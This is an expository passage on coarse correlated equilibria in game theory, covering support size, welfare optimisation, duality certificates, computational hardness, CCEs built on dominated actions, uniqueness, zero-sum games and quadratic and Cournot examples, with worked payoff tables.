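Replacing a correlated equilibrium with a sample of draws from it can reveal an opponent's action. In an example from Babichenko and colleagues, two players play matching pennies, and each also announces a number from 1 to $m$ that has no effect on payoffs. The mediator gives both players the same random number and flips a separate fair coin for each player's matching-pennies action. After $m$ draws, about 37% of the numbers have come up exactly once. If the mediator then picks its recommendations from these draws, a player told one of those numbers can infer what the opponent will do.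 In a CCE, players decide whether to deviate before hearing the number, so they can't use this information.

Correlated equilibria with small supports also exist, but the supports are larger than for CCE. For two players with $m$ actions each, Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that the worst-case support size is of order $\log^2 m/\varepsilon^4$ over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, compared with $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ for CCE.

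Babichenko and colleagues had left open whether the support must also grow with the number of players. Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) show in *Bolzano* that it must. In some $n$-player games, every $\varepsilon$-CCE needs at least on the order of $\log n / (\varepsilon^2 \log(1/\varepsilon))$ profiles in its support. Bolzano is an AI system in which several language models propose proofs and another checks them. It found this proof in four rounds after a researcher suggested the direction.

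### Choosing among the equilibria

Most games have infinitely many CCEs, so the objective of the programme matters. Maximising and minimising the total payoff gives its range across CCEs. Other objectives include one player's payoff and the probability of a chosen group of profiles. In *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011) make the lowest expected payoff of any player as high as possible by adding an unknown $r$, requiring every player's expected payoff to be at least $r$, and maximising $r$.

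The Moulin–Vial game from the first section has a unique correlated equilibrium with a total payoff of 6, and their three-profile CCE has a total of 8. Maximising the total gives 9, the highest total in the table. One solution plays (Centre, Middle) and (Bottom, Right) with probability 1/2 each. Both players earn 4.5, and no fixed action earns more than 3.5. Any probability of (Centre, Middle) between 1/4 and 3/4 also gives a total of 9, but only equal probabilities give both players 4.5, so maximising the worst-off player's payoff selects equal probabilities.

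In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, the total payoff is 1 after a decided round and −2 after a tie. The best CCEs never tie and have a total of 1. The worst have a total of 0. Against any action of the opponent, a player's three fixed actions give payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 in some order, so their average is 0 however the opponent plays. At least one fixed action therefore gives 0 or more, and a CCE must give each player at least that much. The Nash equilibrium attains this minimum total of 0. If ties occur with probability $t$, the total is $1-3t$, so no CCE has ties more than a third of the time.

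The programme can also test whether any CCE puts all its probability on a set $S$ of profiles. Such a CCE exists exactly when the programme still has a solution after we add the condition $p(a)=0$ for every profile $a$ outside $S$. Equivalently, it exists when the maximum probability that a CCE can give $S$ is 1. For the three ties this maximum is 1/3, so no CCE uses only ties.

Optimizing an objective over $\varepsilon$-CCEs also shows how much its best value improves as $\varepsilon$ grows. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) plots the highest total payoff among $\varepsilon$-CCEs against $\varepsilon$ and calls this curve the exploitability welfare frontier. For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Defecting always earns a player 1 more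 than cooperating, so mutual defection is the only CCE and the total is 2. In an $\varepsilon$-CCE, each player can cooperate with probability up to $\varepsilon$. Each cooperator adds 1 to the total, so the frontier is $2+2\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1.

### Proving that a set supports no CCE

When the support test fails, a short proof of the failure always exists. For any set $S$ of profiles, exactly one of these holds:

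- some CCE has its support inside $S$;
- there are weights $y_{i,b} \ge 0$ on the fixed deviations, adding up to 1, for which $\sum_{i,b} y_{i,b}\, g_{i,b}(a) > 0$ at every profile $a$ in $S$.

They cannot both hold. If the weighted gain is positive at every profile in $S$, its average is positive under any distribution on $S$, so at least one deviation has a positive average gain.

Take the set containing (Rock, Paper) and (Scissors, Paper) in rock-paper-scissors with punished ties:

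| Fixed deviation | Gain at (Rock, Paper) | Gain at (Scissors, Paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Row player always plays Scissors | 1 | 0 |
| Column player always plays Rock | −2 | 1 |
| Weights 3/4 and 1/4 on these two | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Neither deviation is profitable at both profiles, but the weighted combination of the two is. For any distribution over these profiles, some player can gain at least 1/4 by deviating. This bound is tight, since putting probability 1/4 on (Rock, Paper) and 3/4 on (Scissors, Paper) makes both gains exactly 1/4.

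To see why suitable weights always exist, imagine a zero-sum game in which one player picks a profile in $S$ and the other picks a fixed deviation and receives its gain. The minimax theorem says that in a zero-sum game it makes no difference which player has to announce a mixed strategy first. Here this means

$$\min_{p \text{ on } S}\ \max_{i,b}\ \sum_{a} p(a)\, g_{i,b}(a) \;=\; \max_{y}\ \min_{a \in S}\ \sum_{i,b} y_{i,b}\, g_{i,b}(a).$$

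The left side is the largest expected gain from deviating, minimized over distributions on $S$. If it is positive, no CCE has its support in $S$, and with the best weights on the right side, the weighted gain is at least that amount at every profile in $S$.

The same equation shows how stable a CCE can be. In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, if each of the six fixed actions has weight 1/6, the weighted gain is 1 at every tie and −1/2 at every other profile. The largest gain is therefore at least −1/2 under any distribution, and the uniform distribution on the six untied profiles achieves this bound.

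Weights can also prove that a total payoff is the highest any CCE can reach. Jiang and Leyton-Brown interpret these weights, which need not add up to 1, as prices on the deviations. The adjusted total at each profile is the total payoff minus the sum of each deviation's gain multiplied by its weight. The highest adjusted total is an upper bound on the total payoff of every CCE, and the best weights make the bound exact. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player's deviation to defecting has weight 1. Each cooperator adds 1 to the total payoff, and the adjustment subtracts 1 for that player's gain from defecting, so the adjusted total is 2 at all four profiles. The weights also give the slope of the frontier. Here, allowing each player an extra $\varepsilon$ of gain raises the highest total by $\varepsilon$ per player.

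### Games too large for a payoff table

With a hundred players and two actions each, the programme has only 200 inequalities about gains but too many unknowns to write out. The weights are more manageable, since there are only 200. They also lead to a proof, without Nash's theorem, that a CCE exists.

Given any weights, suppose each player mixes independently, choosing each action with probability proportional to its weight. (A player whose weights are all zero can use any mixture.) Each player's weighted average payoff from the fixed deviations then equals the expected payoff from their own mixture. The expected weighted gain is therefore zero, so the weighted gain cannot be positive at every profile. No weights can rule out a CCE on the full set of profiles, so one exists.

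The "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm builds on this idea. As Roughgarden explains, it searches for weights that cannot exist. At each step, it proposes weights and shows that they fail. After a polynomial number of steps, it has ruled out all weights, and the profiles it generated are enough to support an equilibrium. A linear programme restricted to those profiles then finds an exact correlated equilibrium, which is also a CCE. The method works whenever a computer can quickly calculate expected payoffs under independent mixing, as it can when each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours in a network. No-regret learning can also produce an approximate CCE.

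Even finding one CCE can be hard in a Markov game, a multi-stage game in which the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that computing a CCE in which play depends only on the current state is hard even if only one player's actions affect the next state.

### Why a better equilibrium is hard to find

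In one-shot games with short descriptions, finding a CCE is usually easy, but finding a good one is hard. The main theorem of Barman and Ligett (2015), *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, concerns multiplayer games that have a polynomial-size description and payoffs computable from it in polynomial time. It states that deciding whether such a game has a CCE with a total payoff strictly greater than that of its worst CCE is NP-hard. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

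The proof starts from a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any profile reaches a target total payoff. Suppose there are ten players and the target is 8. Give every player an extra action, Exit, and change the payoffs:

| Players who exit | Payoff to each player who exits | Payoff to each player who stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | a tenth of the original total |
| Exactly one | 0.8 | 0 |
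| Two or more | 0.1 | 0 |

Everyone exiting is a pure equilibrium with a total payoff of 1, since nobody gains by staying. It is also a worst CCE, because Exit always earns a player at least 0.1.

If some original profile has a total of at least 8, the original profile with the highest total is a pure equilibrium of the new game. Each player earns at least 0.8 there and would earn 0.8 by exiting alone, and no other change can raise the shared total.

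Conversely, suppose some CCE has a total above 1. Profiles in which somebody exits have a total of at most 1, so this CCE must put positive probability on profiles in which everyone stays. Whenever somebody exits, a player who had committed to Exit would do at least as well as by following the CCE. Since committing to Exit can't be profitable overall in a CCE, each player must earn at least 0.8 on average when everyone stays. The average total in those profiles is then at least 8, so at least one original profile reaches the target. An algorithm that could tell whether any CCE has a higher total than the worst one would therefore solve the original problem.

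The problem remains hard even when a small error is allowed. Barman and Ligett show that if a polynomial-time algorithm could decide whether an $n$-player game has a $1/(2n^3)$-CCE with a total at least $1+1/n$ times that of the worst CCE, then every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm. Their hardness result for the exact problem also holds if the aim is to help the worst-off player, and for potential games, in which each player's gain from changing action matches the change in one common function. Some best CCE uses at most one more profile than the total number of actions, so the difficulty lies in finding those profiles rather than in the size of the answer.

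These are worst-case results, and they don't apply to some kinds of game. Jiang and Leyton-Brown show that the best CCE is easy to compute whenever it is easy to find the profile with the highest price-adjusted total. This holds for congestion games in which each player picks a single resource. Barman and Ligett give an efficient method for finding an approximate correlated equilibrium with a total within $\varepsilon$ of the best. It works for games in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions.

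### Mixing only a few strategies

With two players and a full payoff table, the linear programme finds the best CCE in polynomial time. The problem becomes hard if the CCE must be an average of only a few distributions in which the players mix independently. In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) call a weighted average of $T$ such distributions $T$-sparse. They study these because averaging $T$ rounds of play by learners who mix independently in each round gives a $T$-sparse distribution.

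A sparse distribution in this sense may have a large support. The Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors with punished ties uses all nine profiles but is 1-sparse. The uniform distribution on the six untied profiles needs three product distributions, one for each action of the row player. If both players have $m$ actions, every distribution is $m$-sparse, because it can be split by the row player's action in the same way. The linear programme therefore solves the case $T=m$. The case $T=1$ is the problem of finding the best Nash equilibrium, which Gilboa and Zemel showed to be NP-hard in 1989.

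For any constant $\alpha > 0$, there is a constant $c$ such that it is also NP-hard to find an $m^{1-\alpha}$-sparse approximate CCE in which no player can gain more than $m^{-c}$ by deviating and the total payoff is within $m^{-c}$ of that of the best $m^{1-\alpha}$-sparse CCE.

The proof encodes the problem of finding a large clique, a group of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other. Each player picks a node, and both earn a payoff if the nodes are connected or the same, with a small bonus if they are the same. Extra actions let a player profit when the opponent uses any one node too often, so the players have to spread their choices over many connected nodes to earn a high total payoff. The algorithm can therefore recover a large clique from a sparse CCE with a high total payoff. Using $T$ mixtures instead of one reduces the size of the recovered clique by a factor of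 at most $2T$. Even finding a clique within a factor of $m^{1-\alpha}$ of the largest is NP-hard.

Allowing larger errors makes the problem easier. But if $T$ is constant and the allowed errors are sufficiently small constants, the problem probably still takes time $m^{\Omega(\log m)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial. This lower bound assumes a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to find a clique hidden in a random network.

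The same restriction makes the support test hard. Solving one linear programme is enough to decide whether any CCE puts all its probability on a given set of profiles, but deciding whether such a CCE can be an equally weighted average of $m^{1-\alpha}$ independent mixtures is NP-hard, even with no requirement on the total payoff.

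## Comparing coarse correlated equilibria with pure equilibria

Every pure equilibrium is a CCE, and any CCE that puts all its probability on a single profile $a$ is a pure equilibrium. The average in the coarse inequality then has only one term, so the inequality becomes $u_i(a) \ge u_i(b_i, a_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and action $b_i$, which is the definition of a pure equilibrium.

If the players randomise independently, with each player $i$ using a mixed strategy $x_i$, then committing to $b_i$ earns player $i$ $u_i(b_i, x_{-i})$, and the coarse inequality is the condition for a mixed Nash equilibrium. Any CCE that is not a Nash equilibrium must therefore correlate the players' choices. In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) define Nash equilibria as the correlated equilibria in which players randomise independently.

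### Mixtures of pure equilibria

Any mixture of pure equilibria is a CCE. No deviation is profitable at any of the equilibria, so none is profitable on average. In the traffic game, the light could pick (Go, Stop) 90% of the time and (Stop, Go) 10% of the time, which favours the row driver. Neither driver would gain by ignoring the light. The column driver earns only 0.1 on average by following it, but would earn $0.1 - 0.9 \times 5 = -4.4$ by always going and 0 by always stopping.

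This would still be true if each driver could see both lights. Mixtures of pure equilibria are exactly the distributions that players would follow after seeing the whole profile. Correlated equilibrium and CCE allow more distributions because players see less before deciding.

In the traffic game, some CCEs include crashes. Suppose both drivers go at once with probability 1/11, and each of the two pure equilibria has probability 5/11. Each driver earns $5/11 - 5/11 = 0$, the same as by always stopping, and would earn $-25/11$ by always going. No CCE has a higher crash probability, because each driver must earn at least the 0 available from always stopping, and so must go alone at least five times as often as both go.

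### Corners of the set

The set of CCEs is a polytope, and its corners are the CCEs that are not averages of two other CCEs. Pure equilibria are always corners, because an average of two different distributions puts positive probability on at least two profiles.

A mixed Nash equilibrium may not be a corner of the set of CCEs. In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, consider the distribution that gives probability 1/3 each to (Rock, Rock), (Paper, Scissors) and (Scissors, Paper). Each player ties, wins and loses equally often and earns 0. A player who switched to a fixed action would also earn 0, because the opponent uses the three actions equally often, so the distribution is a CCE. Two similar CCEs use the ties (Paper, Paper) and (Scissors, Scissors). Together, the three CCEs cover each of the nine profiles once, so their average is the Nash equilibrium, which is therefore not a corner.

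By the support argument in the previous section, a CCE is never a corner if it uses more than $N+1$ profiles, where $N$ is the total number of actions. When two players each mix over all of their $m$ actions, they use $m^2$ profiles, which is more than $2m+1$ whenever $m$ is at least 3.

The set of correlated equilibria is defined by more inequalities than the set of CCEs, so more Nash equilibria are corners of it, including the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors with punished ties. Rudov and colleagues prove that in generic games, meaning all but a negligible set of payoff tables, a Nash equilibrium is a corner of the correlated set if and only if at most two players randomise. In their introductory example, $n$ players each mix over two actions, so the equilibrium puts positive probability on $2^n$ profiles. A corner can use at most $2n+1$ profiles, so with three or more players the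 equilibrium is not a corner. The same count applies to CCEs, because the two sets coincide when each player has two actions.

Corners of the set of CCE matter when choosing among equilibria because a linear objective, such as the total payoff, always reaches its maximum at one. If a Nash equilibrium is not a corner, then for any linear objective some other CCE does at least as well, and usually better. A pure equilibrium is always the unique best CCE for at least one linear objective, the probability of its own profile.

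### A CCE that shares no action with the equilibrium

CCEs can also be very different from every pure equilibrium. In the following symmetric game, each player has the actions A1, A2, B1 and B2. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player's follow by symmetry.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A2 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
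| B2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

B1 always earns 0.1 more than A1, and B2 always earns 0.1 more than A2. Once both players drop A1 and A2, B1 earns 1 and B2 earns 0 against either remaining action. So (B1, B1) is the only pure equilibrium and the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only sink, in both the preference graph and the best-response graph. Even from (A2, A2), three best responses reach it:

$$(A2,A2)\to(B2,A2)\to(B2,B1)\to(B1,B1).$$

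Now suppose a mediator picks (A1, A1) or (A2, A2) with equal probability. Each player earns 1. A player who opts out faces an opponent who plays A1 half the time and A2 half the time:

| Fixed action | Against A1 | Against A2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| A2 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| B1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The distribution is a CCE with a margin of 0.45, although both players always play a strictly dominated action. The probabilities don't have to be equal. If (A1, A1) has probability $q$, committing to B1 earns $1.1q$ and committing to B2 earns $1.1(1-q)$, so the distribution is a CCE for any $q$ between 1/11 and 10/11. The problem isn't visible in the payoffs either, because (B1, B1) also pays each player 1.

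The players follow the mediator because doing so keeps them coordinated. A player who commits to B1 gains 0.1 when the opponent plays A1 but loses 1 when the opponent plays A2. A player would profit by playing B1 in place of A1 and B2 in place of A2, but can't do that when required to commit to one action.

In a correlated equilibrium, a player can make this change. A player told to play A1 gains 0.1 by switching to B1, whatever the opponent does, so no correlated equilibrium recommends A1. The same argument rules out A2. Each player then knows that the opponent will play B1 or B2, which rules out B2 as well. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (B1, B1).

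Games with four actions per player are the smallest in which a CCE can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Each player must use at least two dominated actions, because a player who always used the same one would profit by committing to some other action. Each player must also have at least two undominated actions, because a single undominated action would dominate all the others and committing to it would be profitable.

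*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an earlier example, in which two players want to coordinate on A or B and each action has an inferior copy that lowers its user's payoff by $\varepsilon$. If both players use the copies and coordinate on each half the time, each gets $1-\varepsilon$, while a player who commits to A or B gets 1/2, so this is a CCE as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2. It resembles a mixture of the two pure equilibria (A, A) and (B, B), except that each player needlessly loses $\varepsilon$. In the four-action game above, the CCE doesn't resemble a mixture of pure equilibria at all. The paper also describes a game in which the players always receive the same payoff and repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves one profile, but playing the three diagonal profiles with equal probability is still a CCE.

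### Dominated actions in more structured games

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs such CCEs in two classes of games that researchers often use to study traffic and resource sharing, so these CCEs are not limited to contrived payoff tables.

Their congestion game has two drivers and two roads. Using a road costs 1 if a driver is alone on it and 2 if both use it. Each driver can also pay an extra charge $\varepsilon$ that brings no benefit, so paying it is strictly dominated. Suppose the mediator always sends the drivers to different roads, choosing each of the two arrangements with equal probability, and has both pay the charge. Each driver's cost is then $1+\varepsilon$. A driver who instead committed to one road without paying the charge would share it half the time, for an average cost of 1.5, so following the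 mediator costs less if $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/2.

The other construction is a valid-utility game, in which players choose sets of items and each player's payoff is at least what their choice adds to the group's total value. Each of two items is worth 1 to a player, but only if the other player does not choose it. With either item, a player can also take a bonus $\varepsilon$ that the other player cannot take. If the mediator sends the players to different items and tells both not to take the bonus, each earns 1. Committing to one item with its bonus earns $1/2+\varepsilon$ on average, which is again worse when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2.

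All the inequalities in these examples are strict, so the CCEs remain CCEs after small changes to the payoffs. Looking only at the corners of the CCE set would not rule out dominated actions. In these examples, some CCE gives probability 1 to the profiles in which everyone uses a dominated action. Maximising this probability over the CCE set is a linear programme, so the maximum is reached at a corner, and that corner also gives these profiles probability 1. Whether learners would reach such a CCE depends on their algorithms.

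Researchers have proposed concepts between CCE and correlated equilibrium that exclude some of the examples but not all dominated actions. Semicoarse correlated equilibrium, for example, also tests whether a player would gain by swapping two actions, playing each whenever the mediator recommends the other. In the four-action game, a player who swapped A1 and B1 would gain 0.1 half the time and lose nothing, because the mediator never recommends B1. So the CCE on A1 and A2 fails this test.

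Piliouras and colleagues give another game in which a dominated action passes the semicoarse tests. The players coordinate on A 40% of the time, on C 40% of the time, and on an inferior version of A 20% of the time. The inferior version's payoff is always 0.2 lower than A's. Replacing it with A would gain $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ on average, but an exchange would also replace A with the inferior version, losing $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. The distribution passes all the other semicoarse tests too, so these tests can fail to remove a dominated action when players also use the better action often enough.

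A CCE can be far from any Nash or correlated equilibrium without using dominated actions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, note that the price is essentially 1 in every Nash or correlated equilibrium. They also give a CCE in which both bidders always make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability. Each wins half the time and earns about 0.271 on average. Neither bidder can do better by switching to a fixed bid. Always bidding slightly more than 0.46 would win half the time and earn about 0.54 per win, or 0.27 on average. Bidding slightly above 0.64 or 0.73 also earns about 0.27, and bidding slightly above 0 earns about 0.25. The average price in this CCE is about 0.46, less than half the price in a Nash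 or correlated equilibrium.

### When the equilibrium is the only CCE

In some games the coarse condition is enough to determine what players do. The simplest case is a strictly dominant action $d$, which does better than every other action of player $i$ whatever the others do. At any profile $a$ where player $i$ plays something else, committing to $d$ gains

$$u_i(d, a_{-i}) - u_i(a) > 0,$$

and at profiles where player $i$ already plays $d$ it gains nothing. If a distribution gave positive probability to any other action, the average gain would be positive. Player $i$ therefore plays $d$ with probability 1 in every CCE. If every player has a strictly dominant action, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the game has exactly one CCE. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves the corresponding result for games with a very large population of identical players.

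If another player has an action that is dominant once the first player plays $d$, the same argument shows that this player must also use it in every CCE, and so on. But each step requires one action that beats all of the player's remaining actions. In the four-action game, B1 beats A1 and B2 beats A2, but no action beats the other three, so the first step already fails.

There is also an exact test for whether a strict pure equilibrium $a^*$ is the only CCE. It is the only one if and only if there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, one for each player, such that

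$$\sum_i \lambda_i \big[u_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] > 0 \quad \text{for every profile } a \ne a^*.$$

Each term is player $i$'s gain from committing to their equilibrium action. If the weighted sum is positive at every other profile, then under any other distribution at least one player gains by making this commitment. The converse follows from the duality used for the short proofs in the previous section. Only commitments to equilibrium actions can have positive weight, because every other deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff at $a^*$.

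When $a$ differs from $a^*$ in one player's action, only that player's term is nonzero, and it is positive because the equilibrium is strict. Strictness alone does not constrain the terms at profiles where several players depart together. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) identifies these joint departures as the reason a strict equilibrium need not be the unique CCE.

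For example, consider this game, in which (Top, Left) is a strict equilibrium:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |

At (Bottom, Right), committing to Top gains the row player 1, but committing to Left loses the column player 3. Equal weights therefore fail. Weights of 4 for the row player and 1 for the column player work:

| Profile | Row player's gain from Top | Column player's gain from Left | Weighted sum |
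|---|---|---|---|
| (Top, Right) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (Bottom, Left) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (Bottom, Right) | 1 | −3 | 1 |

So (Top, Left) is the only CCE. In the four-action game, no weights work, because at (A2, A2) both players lose 1 by committing to B1.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, a CCE always determines a Nash equilibrium, though it may not be one itself. Let $u$ be the row player's payoff, let $v$ be its average under a CCE, and let $x$ and $y$ be the marginal strategies, meaning the overall frequencies with which the row and column players use their actions. The coarse inequalities are

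$$u(b, y) \le v \ \text{ for every row action } b, \qquad u(x, c) \ge v \ \text{ for every column action } c.$$

Averaging the first inequality over the row player's actions, with weights $x$, gives $u(x,y) \le v$. Averaging the second over the column player's actions, with weights $y$, gives $u(x,y) \ge v$. Hence $u(x,y) = v$. By the two inequalities, neither player can improve on $u(x,y)$ by changing action, so $(x,y)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

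*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) also proves an approximate version. In an $\varepsilon$-CCE, each inequality can fail by up to $\varepsilon$. Then $u(b,y)$ is at most $v+\varepsilon$, while $u(x,y)$ is at least $v-\varepsilon$, so the row player can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the marginal strategies. The same bound holds for the column player.

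The error can really double. Take matching pennies without the safe option, and suppose the four profiles have these probabilities:

| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| T | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The row player earns 0.6 and would earn 0.7 by always playing H. The column player earns 0.4 and would earn 0.5 with either fixed action. This is therefore a 0.1-CCE. If the players instead randomised independently with the same frequencies, the row player would use H half the time and earn 0.5, but could still earn 0.7 by always playing H. The possible gain is now 0.2. (The payoffs here add up to 1 instead of 0, which makes no difference to the theorem.)

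The theorem determines the payoffs and gives marginal strategies that form an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which actions occur together. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a mediator could choose one of the three ties uniformly at random. Both players earn 0, and switching to any fixed action would also earn 0 on average, so this is a CCE. The marginal strategies are uniform, as in the Nash equilibrium, but players randomizing independently would tie only a third of the time.

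If the Nash equilibrium is pure and unique, there is no such freedom. Each player's marginal strategy puts probability 1 on one action, so the CCE must put probability 1 on the equilibrium profile. In the Inner Diamond, (Bottom, Right) is therefore the only CCE, even though best responses can cycle through four other profiles forever.

The theorem also covers some games that aren't zero-sum. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* notes that CCEs don't change if a player receives an extra amount that depends only on the other players' actions, and the same is true of Nash equilibria. For instance, if the column player in matching pennies gets a bonus whenever the row player plays H, the game is no longer zero-sum, but the theorem still holds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk extend the theorem to a wider class of rescaled zero-sum games.

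The theorem fails with three players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, the CCE on (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors) has marginal strategies that never use Rock and don't form a Nash equilibrium. This is still true after adding the third player.

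### Firms that choose quantities

Correlation also adds little in some games with a continuous range of actions. In *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*, Harks and von Falkenhausen (2018) study firms that decide how much to sell in one or more markets. The price in each market falls linearly as the total quantity rises, and each firm's cost function is convex, so an extra unit never costs less than the one before. They show that the CCE is essentially unique.

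The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one market. Under any CCE, write firm $i$'s quantity as its average plus a fluctuation $s_i$, and let $S$ be the sum of the fluctuations. If the price falls by $r$ for each extra unit, then the firm's expected revenue from following the CCE differs from its revenue at the average quantities by

$$-r\,\mathbb{E}[s_i S].$$

If the firm instead commits to its average quantity, this difference is zero, because the other firms' fluctuations average out. Committing may also save money, since a fluctuating quantity never costs less on average than a steady one when costs are convex. The term above must therefore be at least as large as the extra cost of fluctuating. Adding this condition over all firms gives

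$$-r\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] \ge \text{total extra cost} \ge 0.$$

The left side can't be positive, so $S$ must always be zero, and fluctuations can't add to any firm's expected cost. In every CCE, the total quantity and price in each market are constant, and the firms' average quantities form the pure equilibrium.

The word "essentially" is needed because one firm may sell more while the other sells less, leaving the total unchanged. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. In the pure equilibrium each sells 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. A mediator could instead pick (3, 5) or (5, 3) with equal probability. The price stays at 4, and each firm earns 12 or 20, for an average of 16. Against an opponent whose average quantity is 4, no fixed quantity earns more than 16, so this is also a CCE. If each extra unit cost strictly more than the last, these fluctuations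 would raise average costs, and the pure equilibrium would be the only CCE.

### Quadratic games with many CCEs

This uniqueness doesn't extend to all games with similarly smooth payoffs. Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium design in an n-player quadratic game*, analyse countries that choose how much to reduce their pollution. If country $i$ abates $q_i$ and the total abatement is $Q$, its payoff is

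$$aQ - bQ^2 - cq_i^2,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive. All countries benefit from total abatement up to a point, but each pays for its own. This is a potential game with a concave potential function, and a theorem of Neyman from 1997 implies that its only correlated equilibrium is the pure equilibrium. When $c$ is greater than $b$, that is also the only CCE. When $c$ is less than $b$, there are many others.

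A two-country example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that whenever one country's abatement falls, the other's rises by the same amount. Following this arrangement keeps the total constant, but each country's own abatement fluctuates with variance $\sigma^2$, which reduces its expected payoff by $c\sigma^2$. A country that commits to its average amount avoids this loss, but the total then fluctuates with the other country's abatement, which reduces its expected payoff by $b\sigma^2$. Following the arrangement is better if $c$ is less than $b$. In the firms' game, the two options earn the same revenue, so correlation can occur in equilibrium only if it doesn't raise a firm's expected costs.

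With $a=1$, $b=2$ and $c=1$, each country abates 0.1 in the pure equilibrium and earns 0.11. If a mediator picks (0.05, 0.15) or (0.15, 0.05) with equal probability, each country earns 0.1075 on average. A country that instead commits to a fixed amount earns at most 0.105, so this is a CCE with a positive margin. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a country told to abate 0.05 knows that the other will abate 0.15 and would do better by abating about 0.067.

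The average quantities don't have to match the pure equilibrium either. Dokka and colleagues calculate the CCEs with the highest total payoff and the highest total abatement for these numbers. In each CCE below, the two countries swap roles with equal probability:

| Distribution | Abatement by the two countries | Total abatement | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
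| Example above | 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.215 |
| Highest total payoff | 0.089 and 0.122 | 0.212 | 0.221 |
| Highest total abatement | 0 and 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.144 |

The best CCE for the countries improves their total payoff by only 0.5%. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, had already shown that such improvements are possible in two-player quadratic games where correlated equilibrium offers none. In the CCE with the most abatement, one randomly chosen country does all the abating, total abatement is 53% higher than in the pure equilibrium, and the total payoff is about 35% lower. A mediator could raise abatement by at most 11.5% without reducing the countries' payoffs.

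With more countries, a mediator who must keep their payoffs from falling can increase abatement by less. In simulations with $c/b = 0.78$, Dokka and colleagues find that the possible increase falls from about 8% with three countries to less than 0.1% with a hundred. But the set of CCEs doesn't shrink to the pure equilibrium. When $c/b$ is 1/2 and payoffs are allowed to fall, some CCE has at least a third more abatement than the pure equilibrium, however many countries there are.

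## Testing whether a sink equilibrium supports a coarse correlated equilibrium

A strict pure equilibrium is both a sink with one profile and a CCE with one profile. Larger sinks are sets of profiles with no probabilities attached, so it isn't obvious how they relate to CCEs. A sink supports a CCE if some probability distribution over its profiles is a CCE. Players could then visit only those profiles, in proportion to their probabilities, and none would regret not having always played one fixed action.

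Every sink of the preference graph contains the support of some coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), but a sink of the best-response graph may not. Even in the preference graph, there may be no CCE whose support is the whole sink.

### Three examples from the ranking of trained policies

Yan and colleagues compared sinks with CCEs because they wanted to rank policies that AI agents had learned. Each action in their game is a policy for a multi-stage game, and its payoff is the discounted long-run reward averaged over the possible starting states. They ranked profiles by the sinks of the best-response graph. Learning algorithms that find CCEs already existed, and they would have been an obvious way to look for good sinks if the two concepts had matched.

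Their Proposition 6 shows that the concepts don't match in general. It has three parts:

1. In some games, no sink is equal to the support of any CCE.
2. In some games, a CCE has a support that no sink contains.
3. In some games, a set of profiles is both a sink and the support of a CCE without being a pure equilibrium.

Each part is only a claim that some game behaves this way, so one example proves it. The proposition doesn't establish how common such games are. All its sinks are sinks of the best-response graph.

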